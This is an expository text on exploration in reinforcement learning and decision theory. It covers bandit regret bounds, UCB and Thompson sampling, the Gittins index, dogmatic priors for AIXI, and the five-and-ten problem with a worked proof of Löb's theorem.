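For A and B, this bound on regret is 40 ln T + 0.9, or about 553 after a million rounds, compared with a regret of 200,000 for a learner that always takes B. The guarantee is useless for fewer than about 1,460 rounds, because it allows more regret than always taking B would cause.

Lai and Robbins (1985) proved how much regret is unavoidable. For any learner that does well on every problem of a given kind, regret must in the long run be at least about

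(gap / d) × ln T

for each inferior arm. With rewards of 0 or 1, and with a and b standing for the values of A and B,

d = b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Here d is 0.087, so the lower bound is 2.3 × ln T, or about 32 after a million rounds.

The quantity d measures how much evidence each pull of B gives about whether B could be as good as A. After n pulls, B's results are typically e^(0.087 × n) times more likely if its value is 0.5 than if it is 0.7, a ratio that reaches a million after about 158 pulls. A learner that plays a million rounds needs roughly that much evidence, because if it stopped testing B much earlier, it would abandon B too often in problems where B is the better arm.

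UCB1's guarantee is about 17 times the Lai–Robbins bound, but its actual regret is lower. If both averages stayed at their true values, UCB1 would pull B about 310 times in the first 10,000 rounds and only about 350 more times in the next 990,000, for a regret of about 131 after a million rounds. A more complicated version, UCB2, plays arms in blocks of increasing length. It can bring the first term of its guarantee close to 2.5 × ln T for A and B, but the second term, which doesn't depend on T, grows without limit as the first approaches that value.

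### Why a bonus that ignores time fails

Banihashem and colleagues studied optimistic learners that rate an arm at its average reward plus √(η/n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm and η is fixed. UCB1 uses the same formula with η = 2 ln t, where t is the total number of pulls so far. With a fixed η, an arm's bonus still shrinks each time the learner pulls it, but it doesn't grow while the learner pulls other arms, as it does in UCB1.

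Suppose η is 2. After a single zero, A's rating is 1.41, so the learner soon tries A again. After nine zeros, A's rating is 0.47, and it stays there unless the learner tries A again. B's average is close to 0.5 and B has its own bonus, so B's rating will most likely never fall that low. The chance of nine zeros in a row is about two in 100,000. Each further unit of η requires about four more zeros, which makes lock-in of this kind about 120 times less likely but not impossible.

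For such learners, Banihashem and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of the order of

T × gap × (1 + ln(1/gap)) × e^(−constant × η) + η/gap.

The first term is the regret from runs that go wrong, and the second is the regret from exploration. With a fixed η, the first term grows in proportion to T, and their matching lower bound shows that no better proof could remove this linear growth. If η instead grows like ln T, with a large enough constant, total regret is on the order of ln T / gap, as with UCB1. A permanent mistake adds more regret in a longer run, so it must be less likely. In their simulations over 10,000 rounds, larger values of η made failures less frequent but did not eliminate them.

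Thompson sampling prevents lock-in by occasionally drawing a value far above an arm's average. Randomness alone isn't enough, because the same failure theorem covers a version of Thompson sampling in which every draw must stay within √(η/n) of the arm's average.

Only some of the choices have to be optimistic. Banihashem and colleagues also consider crowds in which each customer is an optimist with probability q. The others may rate an arm anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, even at the pessimistic end. In the regret bound, the exploration term grows from η/gap to η/(q × gap), while the term for failures stays the same. If one customer in twenty is an optimist, the exploration term is twenty times larger.

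The optimists pull A until it has on the order of η/gap² results. Everyone sees these results, and with that much data even a pessimist rates A too highly for B to stay ahead for long. Epsilon-greedy choice is similar, in that a small share of rounds produces the data that the other rounds need. However, the optimists mostly stop pulling B once its results are clearly worse, while a learner with a constant ε keeps pulling it at the same rate.

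### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for allocating medical treatments, as Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) recount in *Thompson Sampling*. The learner represents its belief about each arm's value as a probability distribution. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Its chance of picking an arm therefore equals the probability it currently assigns to that arm being the best.

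For rewards of 0 or 1, the learner's beliefs are usually Beta distributions. It starts with a uniform belief, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S ones and F zeros, its belief is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which has a mean of (S + 1)/(S + F + 2) and narrows as results accumulate. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a simple extension to rewards between 0 and 1. After a reward of 0.8, for example, the learner records a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise.

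After one zero, the learner's belief about A is Beta(1, 2), which has a mean of 1/3, but a draw from it exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.25. Once the belief about B has settled close to 0.5, the learner therefore tries A in about one round in four. Immediately after the unlucky warm-up, when B's single result is a 1, the learner tries A with probability 1/6.

After k zeros and no ones, a draw for A exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.5^(k + 1), so each further zero doubles the average wait for such a draw.

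| Zeros from A | Chance of this many zeros in a row | Chance that A's draw exceeds 0.5 | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1 in 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1 in 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1 in 2,048 | 2,048 |

Each additional zero doubles the wait but multiplies the chance of such a run by 0.3, so the product of the two is multiplied by 0.6. Long waits therefore add very little to expected regret. This holds because A is better than B. If A's value were below 0.5, the waits would grow faster than the runs of zeros became rare, and the learner would be right to spend little time on A.

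Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove a general version of this. They set a threshold between the two arms' values and write p for the chance that A's draw exceeds it. When B's draw is below the threshold, the learner is at most (1 − p)/p times as likely to pull B as A, or three times as likely if p = 0.25. As results from A accumulate, the average of 1/p approaches 1 exponentially fast, so the number of times the learner pulls B with a draw below the threshold stays bounded. The number of pulls with B's draw above the threshold grows like ln T.

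For any small positive δ, the resulting regret is at most (1 + δ) × (gap/d) × ln T plus a constant that depends on δ. This matches the growth rate in the Lai–Robbins bound. Kaufmann and colleagues had published the first proof of this kind a few months earlier, almost eighty years after Thompson's paper. Agrawal and Goyal also show that, however small the gap is, regret with K arms grows no faster than √(K × T × ln T), which is also the best known guarantee for UCB1.

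The two methods are closely related. Slivkins proves a similar result by comparing the random draws with upper and lower confidence bounds, although a learner using Thompson sampling never calculates such bounds. Bayes-UCB takes its upper bounds directly from the learner's beliefs. In round t, it rates each arm at the value that the arm has only a 1/t probability of exceeding. After k zeros, A's rating is 1 − t^(−1/(k + 1)), which passes 0.5 when t reaches 2^(k + 1), the same number as Thompson sampling's average wait.

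The return to A comes somewhat later because B's rating is still slightly above 0.5 at that point. After ten zeros, with B averaging 0.5, Bayes-UCB returns to A around round 3,900 and UCB1 around round 60. UCB1's bonus is larger because its inequality must hold for any rewards between 0 and 1, and it explores more than necessary when rewards are exactly 0 or 1.

### The effect of a pessimistic prior

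These guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a uniform prior, or starting belief. If the learner instead starts with the belief Beta(1, 21) about A, as if it had seen 20 zeros, A's draw has only a one in 2.1 million chance of exceeding 0.5. If the learner's belief about B has settled at 0.5, it doesn't try A in the first million rounds in about 62% of runs. The learner loses an average of about 420,000 in reward before it first tries A. The next wait averages about 182,000 rounds if that first pull returns 1, and 4.2 million if it returns 0.

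The learner is certain to try A eventually, so this isn't lock-in, but a wait of millions of rounds is just as bad for most practical purposes.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, calculated how a poor prior affects worst-case regret in a simple problem. The learner considers two models. B's value is 0.5 in both, while A's is slightly higher than 0.5 in one and lower by the same amount in the other. Pulling B gives no information about which model is true. If A is better but the learner initially gives this a small probability p, the worst-case regret grows like √(T/p), so reducing p from 0.5 to 0.005 makes it about ten times larger. A good prior reduces the regret, which grows only like √((1 − p) × T) when p is close to 1.

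The proof uses the fact that the average value of 1/p, where p is the learner's probability for the true model, stays constant over time. The chance that p ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is therefore at most one in ten, so a learner that starts at p = 0.5 seldom comes close to ruling out the true model through bad luck. But a learner that starts at p = 0.001 tries A only about once in the first 1,000 rounds, and it can learn only from those rare tries.

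Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general. They also show that the problem extends beyond Bayesian methods, because the guarantee for EXP4, which assigns weights to competing models, depends on the starting weights in almost the same way.

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that regret is at most 14 × √(K × T) on average over the problems the prior describes. This guarantee appears to hold for every prior. It is consistent with Liu and Li because a problem that the prior rates as very unlikely counts for very little in the average, even if the learner does badly on it.

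If the problems actually come from a different distribution, the error in the prior can have a lasting cost. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a limit on the average regret per round:

√(K ln K / (2T)) + √(K × D / 2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here the true distribution of problems and the prior. The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second doesn't. With two arms and D = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 per round. This is only an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller. But *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, in the worst case, regret per round may indeed fail to shrink to zero. The danger is greatest when the prior gives the best action too little chance of being the best.

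### The four remedies compared

| | Epsilon-greedy choice | Optimistic initial values | UCB1 | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a retry | A random pick | An estimate that is still too high | A bonus that grows while the arm waits | A high random draw from the belief about the arm |
| Do retries stop? | Not with a constant ε, but they can if ε falls too fast | They can, once the optimism wears off | No, but they become rarer | No, but they become rarer |
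| Long-run regret | Linear with a constant ε, logarithmic with a suitable schedule | Linear, though the chance of failure can be tiny | Logarithmic | Logarithmic, at the Lai–Robbins rate |
| What the designer must know | For a schedule, a lower limit on the gap | The highest possible reward and how much optimism the problem needs | The range of the rewards | The type of reward distribution and a reasonable prior |
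| Delayed feedback | Some random picks continue | Tends to repeat one arm | Tends to repeat one arm | Choices keep varying |
| Drifting rewards | Keeps checking, and adapts if the step size is constant | Can miss a change completely | Reacts slowly | Reacts slowly |
| Many arms | Spends random picks on poor arms | Must first lower the estimate for every arm | Explores too much | Explores too much |

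Suppose results take 100 rounds to arrive and the learner has just had the unlucky warm-up. If a UCB1 learner updates its ratings only when results arrive, both arms keep the same bonus and B's index stays ahead by 1, so it pulls B in all 100 rounds. In the same period, Thompson sampling pulls A about 17 times, and epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 pulls it about five times.

The standard guarantees for UCB1 and Thompson sampling assume the arms' values stay fixed. Both methods keep trying every arm, but in their standard forms they give old results as much weight as new ones. If A's value fell from 0.7 to 0.3 after 10,000 pulls, A's average would take another 10,000 pulls to fall to 0.5. Discounting old results, for example with a constant step size, reduces this problem but loses the logarithmic guarantee, which depends on averages that keep getting more precise.

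### Head-to-head experiments

In the five-armed bandit problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave to language models, greedy choice got stuck in about half the runs, while UCB and Thompson sampling almost never did.

Thompson sampling attracted little attention for decades, until experiments such as those of Chapelle and Li (2011) showed how well it worked. According to Agrawal and Goyal, Chapelle and Li found regret comparable to the Lai–Robbins bound. In tests on display advertising and news recommendation, Thompson sampling did as well as UCB or better. It also performed better when feedback was delayed. Agrawal and Goyal think this may be because its random choices keep it from repeating an early mistake throughout the delay. Microsoft used the idea in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements in Bing.

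UCB1 explores too much to do well in many experiments. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* also tested a version called UCB1-TUNED, which estimates how variable each arm's rewards are and uses a bonus at most about a third the size of UCB1's. It did substantially better than UCB1 in almost every test. On most of the seven problems, it performed about as well as epsilon-greedy with a schedule tuned separately for each problem, without needing such tuning. The paper does not prove a regret bound for UCB1-TUNED.

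Plain greedy choice does much better when the context varies. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared methods, including epsilon-greedy choice and an approximate form of Thompson sampling, on more than 500 classification datasets. For each example, the learner saw the features, chose a label and found out only how good that label was. RegCB, a method based on confidence bounds, did best overall, and greedy choice was a close second, ahead of most methods that explore on purpose.

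Greedy choice probably benefited from the variety of examples in these datasets, which supplied much of the exploration. But on some datasets greedy choice and RegCB explored too little, and a more cautious method called Cover-NU did clearly better. Such cautious methods often did considerably worse on easy datasets. Bietti and colleagues also point out that the records greedy choice and RegCB produce are unsuitable for evaluating other methods later, because they contain no random choices from which to estimate what other actions would have brought. Their tests did not include rewards that drift over time.

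With very many arms, greedy choice can beat methods with better guarantees. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) studied problems in which the number of arms is at least the square root of the number of rounds. Suppose there are 5,000 arms with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds. Trying each arm once uses half the rounds and loses about 2,500 in reward. A learner that tries only 100 arms, picked at random, loses about 50 on first tries. The best of those 100 arms is worth 0.99 on average, so ignoring the others reduces the total reward by about 100 over all the rounds.

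Running UCB on such a random subset gives regret that grows at close to the best possible rate, √T. The guarantee for greedy choice on a subset is weaker when rewards are normally distributed, at about T^(2/3). But in 400 simulations with such rewards, greedy choice on a subset beat every other method tested, including UCB and Thompson sampling on subsets. Even greedy choice on all the arms beat UCB on a subset. The methods that explore deliberately pulled inferior arms many times after greedy choice had dropped them, while greedy choice usually still had a nearly optimal arm left.

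Bayati and colleagues found the same advantage in a contextual problem with features from a letter-recognition dataset, 300 arms and 8,000 rounds. They generated the arms' rewards artificially and ran the test on 50 versions of the problem. Greedy choice on a random subset again had the lowest average regret. Thompson sampling on a subset had somewhat higher average regret, but its regret varied less between versions. With 8 arms instead of 300, greedy choice did much worse.

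## When a rational learner gives up on the best action

Regret counts every round equally, so a small loss that never ends eventually adds up to more than the loss from any fixed number of extra trials. But a learner that values early rewards more than late ones can have good reason to stop testing an arm before it knows which arm is best.

### Three learners with the same beliefs

Suppose a known payment of 0.5 replaces arm B, so that each round the learner either pulls arm A or takes the payment. The learner starts with a uniform belief about A's value, and its first pull of A returns 0. A's expected value is now 1/3, and the probability that A is worth more than 0.5 is 1/4. The learner's best next choice depends on its aim.

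- If it wants to maximise the next reward, it takes the payment. The payment reveals nothing about A, so the learner makes the same choice forever.
- If it wants to maximise discounted reward, where a reward n rounds away counts γ^n as much as one now, it compares the cost of another pull with the later benefit of finding out that A is better.
- If it must eventually find the best arm, it has to keep trying A at longer and longer intervals, because no number of zeros proves that A is worth less than 0.5.

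In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild asked whether the second aim leads to the same result as the third. He considered a seller who can choose among a few prices but doesn't know how well the product will sell at each. He found that even a seller who follows the plan that maximizes expected discounted profit may never learn which price is best.

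### The Gittins index

When later rewards are discounted, the learner's best plan is to pull the arm with the highest Gittins index, a number calculated for each arm from that arm's results alone. According to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), Bellman studied the choice between a known and an unknown arm in 1956, and Gittins and Jones used his result in 1974 to solve the problem for any number of arms.

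An arm's Gittins index is the known reward that would make the learner indifferent between pulling the arm now and taking the known reward. A learner who pulls the arm can switch to the known reward later if the arm disappoints, so the index is higher than the arm's expected value. The difference reflects what the learner might gain from information. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that, with normally distributed rewards and beliefs, greater initial uncertainty about an arm never lowers its index.

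Once the learner switches to a known payment, it never switches back. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) calls this retirement. The payment never changes, and the unknown arm's Gittins index doesn't change while the learner leaves the arm alone, so if taking the payment is best now, it will be best in every later round. The arm's UCB1 index, by contrast, would rise while the arm went untried.

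*Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some index values for γ = 0.75 from Gittins's 1979 paper. If the table's counts include one success and one failure for the uniform starting belief, the values for arm A are as follows.

| A's results so far | Expected value | Gittins index | Choice against a payment of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.621 | A |
| One 0 | 0.33 | 0.426 | Payment |
| One 1, one 0 | 0.50 | 0.576 | A |
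| One 1, two 0s | 0.40 | 0.464 | Payment |
| Two 1s, two 0s | 0.50 | 0.555 | A |

A single zero at the start therefore makes the learner give up on A forever, which happens in 30% of runs when A's true value is 0.7. A one followed by two zeros has the same effect and happens in another 6.3% of runs. In every case in the table, the learner gives up on A when A's zeros outnumber its ones. If the same holds for larger counts, it gives up on A in 43% of runs.

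A learner that maximises only the next reward would make the same choices here, provided it breaks ties in A's favour. If the payment were 0.6, the next-reward learner would never try A, but the discounted learner would try it at least once because A's index starts at 0.621.

### More patient learners

A simple bound shows how much difference patience makes. Suppose the learner could find out A's exact value with one more pull. After k zeros and no ones, that pull lowers expected reward in the current round by 0.5 − 1/(k + 2). Knowing A's value would then raise expected reward by 0.5^(k + 2)/(k + 2) in every later round, because the learner would pull A if its value was more than 0.5. With discounting, all the later rounds together count as much as γ/(1 − γ) rounds now.

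With γ = 0.9, the later rounds together have the weight of nine undiscounted rounds. After two zeros, another pull gives up 0.25 in expected reward, while perfect information would add only 9 × 0.0156 = 0.14. A real pull provides much less information, so the learner takes the payment. For other discount factors, the same calculation gives how many initial zeros are certain to make the learner give up.

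| γ | Weight of all later rounds | Zeros that are enough | Chance of this start if A's value is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 7 | 0.02% |

These are lower limits on the chance of giving up on A, since the learner might give up after fewer zeros or after a mixed record. A more patient learner makes this mistake less often, but for any γ below 1, enough zeros will make it give up on A. Brezzi and Lai (2000) showed in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* that, in a general bandit model, discounting leads to incomplete learning even when the learner follows the Gittins index.

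The learner is right to give up on A if the goal is to maximize expected discounted reward. After two zeros, A has only a one-in-eight chance of being worth more than 0.5, and any plan that tested A further would earn less discounted reward on average. Judged by regret, however, the learner fails, because at γ = 0.9 its expected regret is at least 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018 per round, or 18,000 over a million rounds.

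A learner can still get very close to the best discounted reward without giving up on learning. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) proves that, for a broad class of problems, there is always a nearly optimal plan that lets the learner find out whatever its data can reveal. Other plans equally close to optimal can have very different long-run results. At γ = 0.9, for example, a plan to pull A again in rounds 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on reduces discounted reward, measured from the start, by less than 0.00002. But when round 100 arrives, the learner no longer discounts the reward it would lose on that pull. If it recalculates its plan then, it will skip the pull, so the designer has to commit it to these pulls in advance.

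The Gittins index also resembles an upper confidence bound. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, for normally distributed rewards and γ close to 1, an arm's index is approximately the value that the arm has a 1 − γ chance of exceeding (1% for γ = 0.99). Bayes-UCB uses a similar rating, but with a chance that falls over time. For designers who care about regret over long horizons, *Optimistic Gittins Indices* proposes approximating the index and increasing the discount factor over time.

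### Beliefs that are never tested

The discounted learner gave up on A after seeing some evidence. In other cases, a false belief about an action can last without any evidence at all. Game theorists study such beliefs under the name of self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it by two conditions:

- each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others;
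- those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies.

A learner may have false beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose a firm earns 0.5 if it stays out of a market. If it enters, a rival can share the market, which gives the firm 0.7, or start a price war, which gives the firm 0. The rival would in fact share, but the firm expects a price war and stays out. The rival never has to respond to an entry, so nothing the firm observes contradicts its belief.

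In the bandit results of Slivkins and colleagues, a decoy has the same structure. It matches the true rewards of the action the learner takes but not those of a better action. A player in a game may be able to correct the error by reasoning about the other players' interests, but a bandit learner can't predict an arm's rewards this way because an arm has no interests. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of the concept in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs. If the firm knew that sharing was also better for its rival, it would expect the rival to share, and it would enter.

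In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, including how they would respond to moves that never happen. Self-confirming equilibrium is generally less restrictive. Fudenberg and Levine gave conditions under which the two produce the same outcomes, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved one of their theorems with a counterexample.

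### A prior that forbids every deviation

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent can have an untested belief of this kind about every action outside its usual policy. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. Even with such a broad prior, whether AIXI eventually discovers the truth depends on how the prior distributes probability among the environments.

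The construction starts with an ordinary prior of this kind and any computable policy, such as "always take B". It then introduces a second environment with a "hell", the paper's term for a state with reward 0 forever.

This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but the first deviation leads to that state permanently. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call dogmatic, combines this environment and the ordinary prior in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

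With ε = 0.1, the agent gives the hell environment a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, and the ordinary prior about 9%. Suppose it has learned that B gives an average reward of 0.5. If it deviates, it gets 0 with probability 91% and at most 1 per round otherwise, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09 per round. This is less than 0.5, so it takes B.

Evidence from B can't change this. Both environments assign the same probability to every reward the agent receives while it follows the policy, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. After a million pulls of B, the agent still gives the hell environment a probability of 91%. A single reward of 1 from A would rule out that environment, but the agent never pulls A. The agent leaves the policy only if it expects at most 0.1 per round from staying, because it then has little to lose.

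Even a 29% probability of hell is enough to make B look better if the agent would otherwise expect 0.7 per round from A. More patience doesn't make the dogmatic agent try A, because the feared loss is permanent, and giving the future more weight increases both that loss and the possible gain. The Gittins learner, by contrast, gives A more chances as γ rises.

A learner can keep following a bad policy even with full feedback. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. Its dogmatic prior makes it believe that deviating from a particular policy would ruin everything afterwards. The agent keeps following that policy, which gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would be right half the time. Seeing the correct bits doesn't refute its belief about what would follow a different prediction.

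The result applies to Bayesian agents in general, not only to AIXI, if the designer can weight the possible environments freely. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction by giving each environment a twin that behaves the same while the agent follows the policy but punishes deviations, and putting most of the weight on the twins. Leike and Hutter note an exception where the Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best possible value, which is when the agent can always get from any state to any other and looks further and further ahead over time.

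Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but it is hard to rule out in a principled way. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and program length depends on the programming language. For ε = 0.1, a language can produce the dogmatic prior by making ordinary programs at most four bits longer. Attempts to identify a single natural programming language have failed. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, which can persist indefinitely if AIXI explores too little.

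### Optimism over a set of models

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average over models with a maximum. Their agent finds the combination of model and policy with the highest expected reward and follows that policy. In the dogmatic example, if the agent treats the ordinary prior and the hell environment as separate models, A has a higher expected reward under the ordinary prior, so the agent tries A.

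Their example of a line of six states shows the difference. The agent starts in the first state, which gives a reward of 0 per step. The next four states each give −1 per step, and the last gives either +1 or −1. Suppose both are equally likely and γ = 0.9. If the last state gives +1, walking to the end and staying there is worth about 3.1. If it gives −1, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. The average is −1.5, so a Bayesian agent never leaves the first state, even if the last one really gives +1. The optimistic agent makes the trip once and learns which reward the last state gives.

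The guarantee is strongest when the agent has a finite set of deterministic models that includes the true one. The agent uses the model that predicts the highest achievable reward until an observation contradicts it, then switches to the one that predicts the highest among those left. Each contradiction removes at least one model, so the agent eventually stops switching. From then on, it receives exactly the reward its model predicts, which is at least as much as the best policy can achieve. The agent is therefore acting optimally, even if its model is wrong about actions it doesn't take.

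The number of rounds in which the agent's prospects fall short of the best available by more than a tolerance ε is at most

(number of models − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

With ten models, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and a highest possible value of 10, the bound is about 207 rounds. It grows in proportion to the number of models, which can be enormous. Sunehag and Hutter reduce the bound by building models from separate laws, each of which predicts some features of the next observation. Ten unknown yes-or-no features allow 1,024 models but require only 20 laws, and refuting one law removes every model that contains it.

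For random environments, one version of the guarantee uses a finite set of priors, each of which must assign nonzero probability to the true environment. From some point on, at least one prior must also always predict at least as much reward as the best policy can achieve. If every prior in the set is dogmatic, this second condition can fail, and the agent may never deviate from its policy.

Sunehag and Hutter also argue that this optimism is rational in a weaker sense than usual. The strict axioms require an agent that accepts one side of a bet to reject the other, unless it is indifferent, and this forces it to use a single probability distribution. Sunehag and Hutter allow an agent to find both sides acceptable, because an agent that sees the outcome only if it bets can learn something useful by betting.

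As with R-max, optimism doesn't protect the agent from mistakes it can't undo. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one model, then choose optimistically among the rest. But if the set includes a dogmatic model, this precaution would again forbid every deviation.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

Thompson sampling can also escape a dogmatic prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment until nearly all the discounted weight has passed, and then draws again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 99% of the weight has passed after 44 rounds.

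If the dogmatic agent's two environments are separate hypotheses, it draws the ordinary one about one time in 11. If the best policy there is to pull A, the agent does so for the whole period, and the first reward of 1 rules out the hell environment. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would never run that test.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The proof requires the true environment to belong to a countable set of hypotheses and have positive prior probability. It doesn't establish how fast the difference shrinks, and the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

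Sublinear regret also requires an assumption called recoverability. An agent that acts badly and then switches to the best policy must lose less and less, as time goes on, compared with one that acted well from the start. This requirement is very strong with a constant γ, because the agent always looks the same distance ahead, so the environment must allow faster and faster recovery. It is easier to satisfy with a discount function that makes the agent look gradually further ahead.

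Without recoverability, the first theorem can hold for an agent that has ruined its prospects. Once an agent is in a trap where every action gives 0, it counts as optimal because all its actions are equally good. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this guarantee has to explore the traps, in case one of them contains something valuable.

They also give a bandit example in which giving up on the best arm is the better choice. One arm is known to pay slightly less than 1. Among n other arms, one pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent doesn't know which. Suppose n is 100, the known arm pays 0.95 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the known arm forever, while Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the other arms on average before it finds the best one. After 100 rounds, the Bayes-optimal agent has a regret of 5 and Thompson sampling has a regret of about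 50. Thompson sampling catches up only after about 1,000 rounds, when discounting has reduced the value of rewards to almost nothing.

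## The five-and-ten problem

A dogmatic prior keeps an agent away from an action by making the action look disastrous from the start. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can form an equally unfounded belief without such a prior, by reasoning about its own program. The agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the ten, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that some reasonable-looking designs take the five.

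The difficulty arises because the agent is part of the world it reasons about. A chess program can work out what follows from each move because its own code isn't part of the game. An agent with a complete description of its world has a description of its own program, so it can in principle work out which bill it will take. To compare the bills, it must then determine what would happen if it took the other one, even though it has already concluded that it won't.

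Researchers have tried to express this question as a logical "if … then", as a conditional probability and as a price in a betting market. In each case the agent can still take the five, though for a different reason.

### Agents that search for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U. Each can refer to the other's code, and U returns the amount of money the agent gets.

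```
A():
  spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
    "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
    where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
  if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
  otherwise, return 10

U():
  if A() = 10, return 10
  if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent searches for a proof that the five is better and takes the ten by default if it finds none. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though one would expect the search to fail.

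The explanation is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It holds for formal systems that include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) notes. Suppose the system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". The theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. With □P standing for "P is provable", this is

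□(□P → P) → □P.

The statement "if P is provable, then P is true" expresses a system's own reliability about P. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this statement only if it can prove P itself.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
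2. The system can also prove that L is provable, since it can check any proof. Together with step 1, this makes P provable.
3. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, then P.
4. Step 3 is the sentence L, so the system has now proved L. By step 3 again, it has proved P.

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), these steps need only the ability to form sentences like L and three common rules about provability. Standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same rules, so they become inconsistent when they allow such sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

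To apply the theorem to the agent, let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is more than 0, it returns 5.
3. U then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the condition in the second half of P is false. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half is true as well.
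5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this itself, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Because the agent's search is finite, a rigorous version of the argument must also track the length of the proofs. An agent that stopped searching too early would take the ten by default, so in this case more reasoning leads to a worse choice.

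Step 4 depends on the logical meaning of "if", under which "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So which of these statements are true depends on what the agent does.

| Statement | If the agent takes the five | If the agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| If it takes the ten, it gets 10 | True | True |
| If it takes the ten, it gets 0 | True | False |
| If it takes the five, it gets 5 | True | True |
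| If it takes the five, it gets 0 | False | True |

Once the agent takes the five, "if it takes the ten, it gets 10" and "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" are both true. The two statements are consistent because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because it can prove that taking the ten would bring nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the five. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake to find. Demski and Garrabrant use the broader term "spurious counterfactual" for reasoning that doesn't use proofs.

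*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simpler example with the same structure. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or do something terrible, worth −100. Its rule is to do the terrible thing if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Such a proof would make the agent do the terrible thing, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and the agent does it. The rule treats a prediction of the agent's action as a reason for the action, and the five-and-ten agent's rule does the same, though less obviously.

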